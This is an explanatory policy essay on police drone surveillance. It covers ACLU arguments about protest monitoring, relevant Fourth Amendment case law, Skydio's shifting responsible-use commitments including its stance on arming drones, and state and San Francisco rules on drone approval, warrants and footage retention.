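The ACLU's *Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (Stanley, 2024) argues that many people who fear the police won't attend a protest if they expect a camera to record them, because they can't know what will happen to the recording. By this argument, drones can discourage assembly even if the police never misuse the footage. The paper cites a long history of police surveillance of dissidents, from labor and civil rights activists to Black Lives Matter. A man in Asheville, North Carolina,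 complained of a drone over a gathering of about 20 people, and an activist told Stanley of police flying low over a crowd to intimidate it.

This makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish its size. The March protest in Los Angeles drew tens of thousands of people despite the drones, but that turnout doesn't show how many others, such as noncitizens or people on probation, stayed home. Losing five people would matter a great deal to a rally of 20, yet no crowd estimate would detect it. Researchers could survey people who had considered attending and ask what decided them, or compare the plans of people who had and hadn't learned of the drones beforehand.

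According to an officer Stanley heard at a conference, San Antonio's police don't record when they use drones to monitor crowds, out of concern for privacy. That is a real restraint, but marchers can't tell whether a drone overhead is recording, so any deterrent effect it has is probably the same either way.

Stanley concedes that a drone could someday help police deal with a real threat at a peaceful march. He wants police to weigh that chance against the drone's effect on everyone else, and adds that they could launch one within minutes if a clash broke out. This point gets stronger as DFR programs get faster, because a department that promises to reach any call in two minutes has little need to keep a drone above a quiet crowd for seven hours.

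### What the ACLU asks for, and how its opponents reply

The ACLU's standing rule, on its *Domestic Drones* page, allows police to use a drone with a warrant, in an emergency, or when they have "specific and articulable grounds" to expect evidence of a crime. The ACLU has never called for a national ban on police drones. Its 2023 white paper applied the rule to DFR and placed programs such as Chula Vista's in a "gray area" because so many 911 calls aren't true emergencies. The paper recommended limiting DFR to genuine emergencies and adopting legally binding privacy and transparency rules. According to GCN (2023), it recommended that city councils or other legislators write those rules, rather than the police. It also advised police to hold off on new DFR programs until people better understood their effects.

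The 2024 paper added a "steep presumption" against flights over gatherings. If a community permits them anyway, Stanley wants police to document why each event needs a drone, considering its size, the risk of disorder and its political sensitivity. Police should record only violence, other crimes and their own use of force, and never use video to identify peaceful participants. He wants footage of police using force to be made public under fixed rules, much like body-camera footage, and he doesn't want police drone flights to prevent journalists from flying their own. He and Bry both think drone video can be used to hold officers to account.

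The national ACLU has changed its rule little since then, but its tone has hardened. In September 2025, Stanley wrote that the organization was "very concerned" about DFR programs and "vehemently" opposed patrols. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, Stanley (2026) worried that new regulations would let police, government and companies use drones but shut out ordinary people. Some local affiliates go further. Those in California favor banning police drones outright, and in August 2026, a day after Honolulu's program began, ACLU of Hawaiʻi (2026) called for a halt until the city council passed binding rules.

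Matt Sloane, whose firm Skyfire advises agencies on drone programs, pressed Stanley on the 2023 white paper in a recorded discussion (McNabb, 2023, *ACLU Calls for Strict Limits on Police Drones*). Sloane had earlier told Stanley that Skyfire was talking to five or six departments a week and that DFR was about to expand rapidly. The paper used that forecast as evidence that limits were needed.

A white paper from the Life Safety Alliance responds more directly. SecurityInformed reports that the paper's co-publishers include the Miller Center on Policing and Community Resilience at Rutgers University and an association of police trainers. The paper acknowledges that the ACLU and other groups "make valid points" that police should heed, but concludes that "most of the concerns are speculative" and that the successes and promise of drones outweigh them.

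Some of the fears are speculative, such as swarms of drones patrolling a whole city around the clock, but drones have already patrolled Beverly Hills and flown over protests in New York and Los Angeles. These flights are better documented than either the harm from them or the benefits, and most claims of benefits rest on figures from vendors and police. Asking critics to wait for proof of harm also has a drawback, since a city finds it much harder to give up a program once it has bought the docks and trained the pilots.

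Bry gave his best answer on the podcast when he asked whether you would want a drone there in 30 seconds if somebody were breaking into your house. Most people would say yes, and so would the ACLU, which doesn't object to drones in specific emergencies. But people who want a drone at a burglary may not want one at a rally. A department could send drones only to urgent calls and keep nearly all of the benefit Bry describes.

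### Why the Fourth Amendment gives no clear answer

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. Watching someone counts as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In two 1980s cases, the Supreme Court let police look down from aircraft without a warrant.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers with a tip that a man was growing marijuana behind two high fences flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet and saw the plants with the naked eye. The Court ruled 5–4 that this wasn't a search, because anyone flying past could have seen them. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a deputy in a helicopter at 400 feet looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof. The police won again, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote, asked whether the public flew at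 that height often enough that nobody could reasonably expect privacy from observation at that altitude.

Four hundred feet is also the usual ceiling for small drones, including hobbyists' drones, so police can argue that they see only what a neighbor with a drone could see. A defendant can reply that the officers in both cases used their own eyes, while an X10 carries a telephoto lens and a thermal camera. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police need a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager if the public doesn't generally use such devices. That protection could weaken as thermal cameras become common.

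The main ruling on the other side is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes with wide-angle cameras over about 90 percent of the city during the day, and the company kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, but an analyst could follow a dot from a crime scene back to a house. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and four other states, ruled 8–7 that the program violated the Fourth Amendment because it let police reconstruct people's movements over time.

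A DFR flight doesn't closely match either precedent. It can show a face, which the Baltimore planes couldn't, but it usually covers one place for half an hour. A city with dozens of docks that kept all its video and searched it for a car or a red jacket would come closer to the Baltimore program. The court didn't say how many separate flights would add up to an unlawful search. In StateScoop's *‘Drones as first responders’ programs need guardrails, says ACLU*, Stanley said courts might be less clear about drones than they were about the planes, which is one reason the ACLU wants legislators to act first.

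State courts haven't settled the matter either. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), Alaska's Supreme Court held that the state constitution requires police to get a warrant before using a zoom lens from a plane to look into the area around a home. Two months later, in *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, Michigan's Supreme Court held that a township could use drone photographs of a man's yard in a zoning dispute even if taking them had been an illegal search. The court did not decide whether it had been.

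These cases give little protection to protesters in plain view on a public street. The First Amendment protects the right to assemble, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about Army surveillance of civilian political activity, the Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue merely because a surveillance program makes them afraid to speak. They have to show a specific harm or the threat of one. Someone who stayed home because of a drone would find that difficult. A marcher whom police identified from the drone's video and arrested would have a stronger claim.

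## Skydio's principles and the public rules that limit police use

The Constitution does not restrict most police drone flights, so tighter limits come from Skydio's own promises, statutes and local policies. How well each protects people depends on what it forbids, whom it binds, who can check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

### What Skydio has promised

Skydio published its Engagement and Responsible Use Principles in July 2020. In *Skydio Mission and Responsible Use Principles*, Bry described two tenets of the company's approach: companies must confront the potential misuse of their products, but private industry shouldn't be the final judge of what is acceptable. A month later, an association of emergency agencies released the "Five C's," a set of rules for police and fire drones that it had written with Skydio's help. Skydio has since added a page of principles on transparency,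 privacy and security. It has also added a transparency dashboard, a public web page where a department can list its flights.

| Company limit | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles | Sales to repressive regimes; putting weapons on Skydio's drones | Skydio, by its own choice | Mostly Skydio and reporters | Bad publicity |
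| Five C's | Random or mass surveillance; armed police drones | Agencies that adopt them | The agency and its city council | Whatever the agency's own rules provide |
| Current principles | Selling customers' data or sharing it without permission | Skydio | Customers and security auditors | A claim by the customer, if the contract repeats the promise |
| Transparency dashboard | Nothing | Agencies that choose to publish | Anyone online | Nothing automatic |

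The Five C's are stricter than much of today's DFR policing. DRONERESPONDERS's *An Introduction to The Five C's* recommends that agencies broadly adopt the ACLU's rule, which limits police flights to emergencies and searches for evidence of a specific crime. That rule would bar sending a drone to a water leak, as Chula Vista has done, or by default to every 911 call, as Bry now favors. The sample list of approved missions includes searches, fires, warrants and bridge inspections, but not patrols. In *Skydio's Public Safety Commitment to the Responsible Use of Drones*, Groves, who had led the Justice Department's drone program before joining the company, promised that Skydio would encourage its customers to adopt the rules and would build them into its training. That promise does not make the rules a condition of sale, so a department can buy the drones and ignore them.

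In its 2020 principles, Skydio wrote about its effect on "communities and countries" and committed to anticipating and countering misuse. Its current principles page is about data and doesn't mention weapons or repressive regimes. It opens with a promise to customers: "You own and control your information." The customer here is the police department, so the promise doesn't cover the people filmed. Skydio may also keep anonymized footage to improve its products if the department's contract allows it. The department can decline, but the people filmed have no say in the decision.

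Still, the newer promises are easier to verify. Outside firms test Skydio's security, and customers could notice if the company handed over their data. It would be harder for outsiders to judge whether Skydio had done enough to counter misuse.

The dashboard shows where a drone flew, what call it was responding to and what ground its camera covered, but not the video. Bry told The Verge that Skydio added the camera's coverage after a woman feared that police had filmed her on her property. He said that with the new feature, she could see that they hadn't. When the interviewer, Nilay Patel, asked who outside the company could confirm such data, Bry pointed to elected sheriffs and the mayors who appoint police chiefs, which is political accountability rather than an independent audit.

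DroneXL objects that publishing flight records afterward doesn't stop a department from hovering a drone over a protest. That's true, but The Intercept could count the protest flights in Los Angeles only because the police and Skydio had published flight data. A dashboard gives critics evidence, but someone with authority over the police still has to act on it.

### The promise not to arm drones

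In 2020, Skydio wrote, "We will not put weapons on our drones," and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. On The Verge's *Decoder* podcast of June 15, 2026, Patel asked Bry whether there was anything he wouldn't let the military do with Skydio's technology. Bry answered, "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong." He said that earlier statements had led people to believe Skydio would prevent the military from arming its drones, and that he no longer thought it should.

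Bry also confirmed that the US Army had experimented with grenade droppers on Skydio drones and that some people had wanted the company to stop the tests. A year earlier, DroneXL had reported that soldiers at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany dropped live grenades from an X10D using a 3D-printed release.

DroneXL calls this exactly what Skydio had said it wouldn't do. The promise literally covers only what Skydio itself attaches, and soldiers used the dropper. But a ban would achieve little if any customer could get around it with a 3D printer, and Bry accepts that people had understood the promise more broadly. He did not withdraw the opposition to fully autonomous weapons. The 2020 wording was still on Skydio's website when he spoke.

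Bry mainly argues that soldiers should choose their tools, not engineers "in a Silicon Valley office," because soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders. He adds that a company's refusals produce "adverse selection," restraining only the buyers who were already the most careful. The American military has lawyers who read the terms of service, so it would obey a ban or buy something else, while terrorists would ignore the ban.

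Kesteloo, DroneXL's editor, agrees that adverse selection is a real problem, but notes that the argument removes every constraint on a defense contractor's products and comes from that contractor's chief executive. Patel raised a different problem, that deciding how a weapon is used is different from building it. Skydio can't control what an enemy attaches to a stolen drone, but it can decline to design the mount or the targeting software, leaving the enemy to make them.

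Adverse selection is an even weaker reason to drop limits on police sales. The argument depends on the assumption that law-abiding customers follow a vendor's terms. American police departments are law-abiding customers, so most would probably comply with a ban on arming their drones. Bry left room for such a limit in his 2020 announcement, where he paired deference to government with a company's duty to confront misuse. In the interview he kept the deference but said little about the duty.

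### Armed police drones

Bry was talking about the Army, which answers to Congress and must follow the laws of war. Police answer mainly to state and local governments, many of which have no rule on armed drones. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argued for EFF that companies' internal ethics currently do more than legislation to keep weapons off police drones. He fears that military equipment will reach police, as surveillance balloons did, and that Skydio's many police contracts would make this easy. He names no police department that has armed a Skydio drone.

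Guariglia's claim is too strong for guns and explosives. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited anyone, including police, from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" without FAA authorization. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $25,000. But the law defines such a weapon as one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so a department could argue that pepper spray doesn't count. Illinois forbids police to arm drones at all, while North Dakota's 2015 law bans only lethal weapons.

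EFF therefore wants cities and states to ban all weapons on police drones and ground robots, including Tasers, rubber bullets and deliberate collisions, and to stop buying armed models. Guariglia's most immediate example is Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools in the fall of 2026. Its drones would crash into a gunman or spray him with an irritant. Guariglia argues that demonstrations against stationary mannequins don't show that this would work in a crowded corridor, and that a gunman shooting at the drone could hit the people behind it.

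In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company still announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

This history matters more now that Axon is to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to American police. Skydio's principles bind Skydio but not Axon. Axon's own advisers couldn't stop it from announcing the Taser drone, although their resignations probably helped to halt the project. A city that wants a weapons ban or a public dashboard would be safer writing it into the purchase contract than relying on either company's website.

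### State laws on approval, warrants and footage

Unlike company principles, statutes give someone outside the company and the police the power to intervene:

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 481 (California, 2021) | Acquiring drones, or using them in new ways, before elected officials approve a policy in public | California police and sheriffs | Elected officials and the public, through annual reports | No fine; officials can refuse renewal, and residents can go to court |
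| Florida's drone law (2013) | Gathering evidence by drone without a warrant, with exceptions | Florida police | Judges and the people filmed | Courts exclude the evidence; people can sue |
| California Public Records Act | Withholding records that no exemption covers | California agencies | Anyone who requests a record | A court can order release and make the agency pay legal fees |

Florida's drone law has wide exceptions that let police fly without a warrant to prevent imminent danger to life, find a missing person or watch a crowd of 50 or more. Because of the crowd exception, the law restricts drone flights over a suspect's yard more than flights over a rally.

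California has no comparable statute, because Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a drone warrant bill in 2014. But in *People v. Cook* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that police violated the California constitution when they examined an enclosed backyard from an aircraft without a warrant. The ruling provides more protection than federal law does, but it does little to help defendants because, since a 1982 ballot measure, California courts have generally excluded illegally gathered evidence only when the federal Constitution requires it.

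In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), newspaper publisher Arturo Castañares sought a month of drone video from Chula Vista. The city refused, arguing that all of it was investigative, and a trial judge agreed. A state appeals court ruled that police can't treat every flight as investigative, since a drone might be sent to a loose mountain lion, a water leak or a stranded motorist with no sign of a crime. The court sent the case back for the judge to sort the videos, but the city could still argue that privacy or the work of redaction justified withholding some.

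*Castañares* is in tension with the privacy groups' demand for quick deletion. If a city erases routine video after 30 days, a resident who learns of a flight six weeks later can no longer obtain the footage. Keeping flight logs longer than the video would help with both privacy and public access, provided that the logs give a specific purpose for each flight.

### San Francisco

San Francisco voters approved Proposition E in March 2024 with 54 percent of the vote. According to the Board of Supervisors' summary, the measure lets police use drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. Until January 1, 2027, the supervisors need eight votes to change those provisions.

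San Francisco police acquired drones that May. In *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, a statement from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, Tu says they broke state law by skipping the approval that AB 481 requires. The police rely on Proposition E, and describe themselves in their draft policy as "mandated to use" drones under it. Tu replies that a state law takes precedence over a local one. She has the better argument about the purchase, since local voters can't ordinarily waive a state requirement. The supervisors approved a drone policy later in 2024, after the police had acquired the drones.

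The next dispute was over how police used the drones. The San Francisco Public Defender's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter co-signed by the ACLU of Northern California, EFF and a dozen other groups, points out that the 2024 policy didn't authorize patrols. The department's 2025 report nevertheless listed patrols among the reasons for 1,122 deployments. In mid-2026, the supervisors unanimously passed a resolution approving "continued use" as that report described it. The signatories argue that the resolution wasn't enough, because AB 481 requires an ordinance, passed before a new use begins. Even if they're right, the episode exposes a weakness in the law, because the officials who were supposed to object voted for the flights.

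On June 30, 2026, the San Francisco Police Department proposed much broader rules. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026) would let officers fly drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed," apart from a short list of prohibited uses. The list included harassment, monitoring people because of race or religion, and using a drone "as a force option," which amounts to a local ban on arming one. It did not mention patrols or protests.

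San Francisco's Department of Police Accountability, which investigates complaints against officers, made nine recommendations. The police declined to put any of them in the policy and moved one, on audits, to a separate order. The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses* records their reasons. Asked for guidance on protests, the police answered that the drone unit was "not interested in using this tool to monitor First Amendment participants." On privacy, they described drones in public airspace as extensions of officers' eyes. The police said they would welcome a court ruling if advocates sued, and would adjust to it.

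The assurance about protests is hard to rely on because police had flown drones over the city's Pride celebration for more than five hours in June 2024, according to San Francisco Chronicle reporting that the San Francisco Public Defender cites. The police also told the oversight agency that the policy already required monthly public flight logs, but the June draft mentions only annual reports.

The retention rules were also weak. Proposition E limits "public footage" to 30 days unless a captain or higher-ranking officer extends it for an open criminal investigation. The draft defines public footage as video with no value as evidence, which leaves the police to decide what the limit covers. Police keep anything relevant to a case for at least two years, and the program manager may share footage with partner agencies. The letter's signatories want those agencies to accept the same limits,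 since they could keep their copies after the original is deleted. The accountability department had another reason for doubt because, in an earlier audit of a two-year limit on recordings of political events, it found police files going back to antiwar demonstrations in 2003. The police replied that Evidence.com, where they store drone video, logs who opens each file.

Encryption doesn't protect live video if a sharing link lets anyone watch it. In July 2026, WIRED reported that a Skydio link had left the San Francisco Police Department's live feeds open to anyone, with no password, for about six months. The feeds included thermal video, locations and footage of people in custody. *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (Redmond, 2026) reports that a police captain told the Police Commission in September that the department had fixed the leak but didn't know whether anyone else had seen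 the data.

The commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, resisted approving the draft at that meeting. On September 28, Lipton and Hussain called the proposal "grossly inadequate" and warned on EFF's behalf that it could bring untargeted surveillance of the whole city. Critics could point to Chula Vista, Corona, Culver City, Bakersfield and Woodland, where police departments still fly drones but bar their use for general patrols.

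On October 14, the commission voted 5–1 for an amended version, which still needed the Board of Supervisors' approval. It bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant to deliberately look into a home or an enclosed yard, according to *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). The yard rule turns the principle of *Cook* into an instruction officers can follow. But the policy also permits flights for "public safety," and a police supervisor could describe almost any patrol that way.

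### Whether local votes work as a check

Bry told The Verge that city councils have to approve all of Skydio's police contracts, and that residents who object can speak at the meeting. He cited Flock Safety, a maker of license plate readers, as proof that the process works, since some cities have removed its cameras after public opposition. Five years earlier he had worried that the public would resist drones too, but he said "we just haven't seen that."

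By October, hearings in San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton had become heated, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). Police wanted to use drones on everyday patrols as well as in emergencies, and residents worried about warrantless searches and stored data. These disputes arose partly because a state law, AB 481, requires police to disclose their plans and defend them in public. In a state without such a law, a council might approve the same drones as a single item in a budget.

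Elected officials don't always make the decision, however. In Los Angeles, the Police Commission, whose members the mayor appoints, voted in June 2025 to allow DFR flights. Until then, the department had used its nine drones mainly for barricaded suspects and explosives, according to Los Angeles Times' *LAPD allowed to use drones as ‘first responders’ under new program* (2025). In April 2026, Pasadena's oversight commission, by contrast, recommended guidelines before the police bought new drones and left the final decision to the city council, according to Pasadena Now's *Chief Outlines Four-Platform Vision for Police Drones* (2026).

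Private money can also weaken a council's control, because a council that doesn't have to fund a purchase has less reason to examine it. The Las Vegas police had received donations for Skydio drones from Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in Skydio. When Patel raised the controversy over Skydio in Las Vegas and the private interests behind it, Bry turned to the example of Flock.

A city can cancel a police drone program, as Seattle did in 2013. Its police had bought two small drones with a federal grant, and many council members learned of them only afterward. After angry public meetings, Mayor Mike McGinn ended the program that February. The drones had not yet flown any police missions, so Seattle had little to give up compared with a city that has a working DFR program. The department later gave the drones to Los Angeles.
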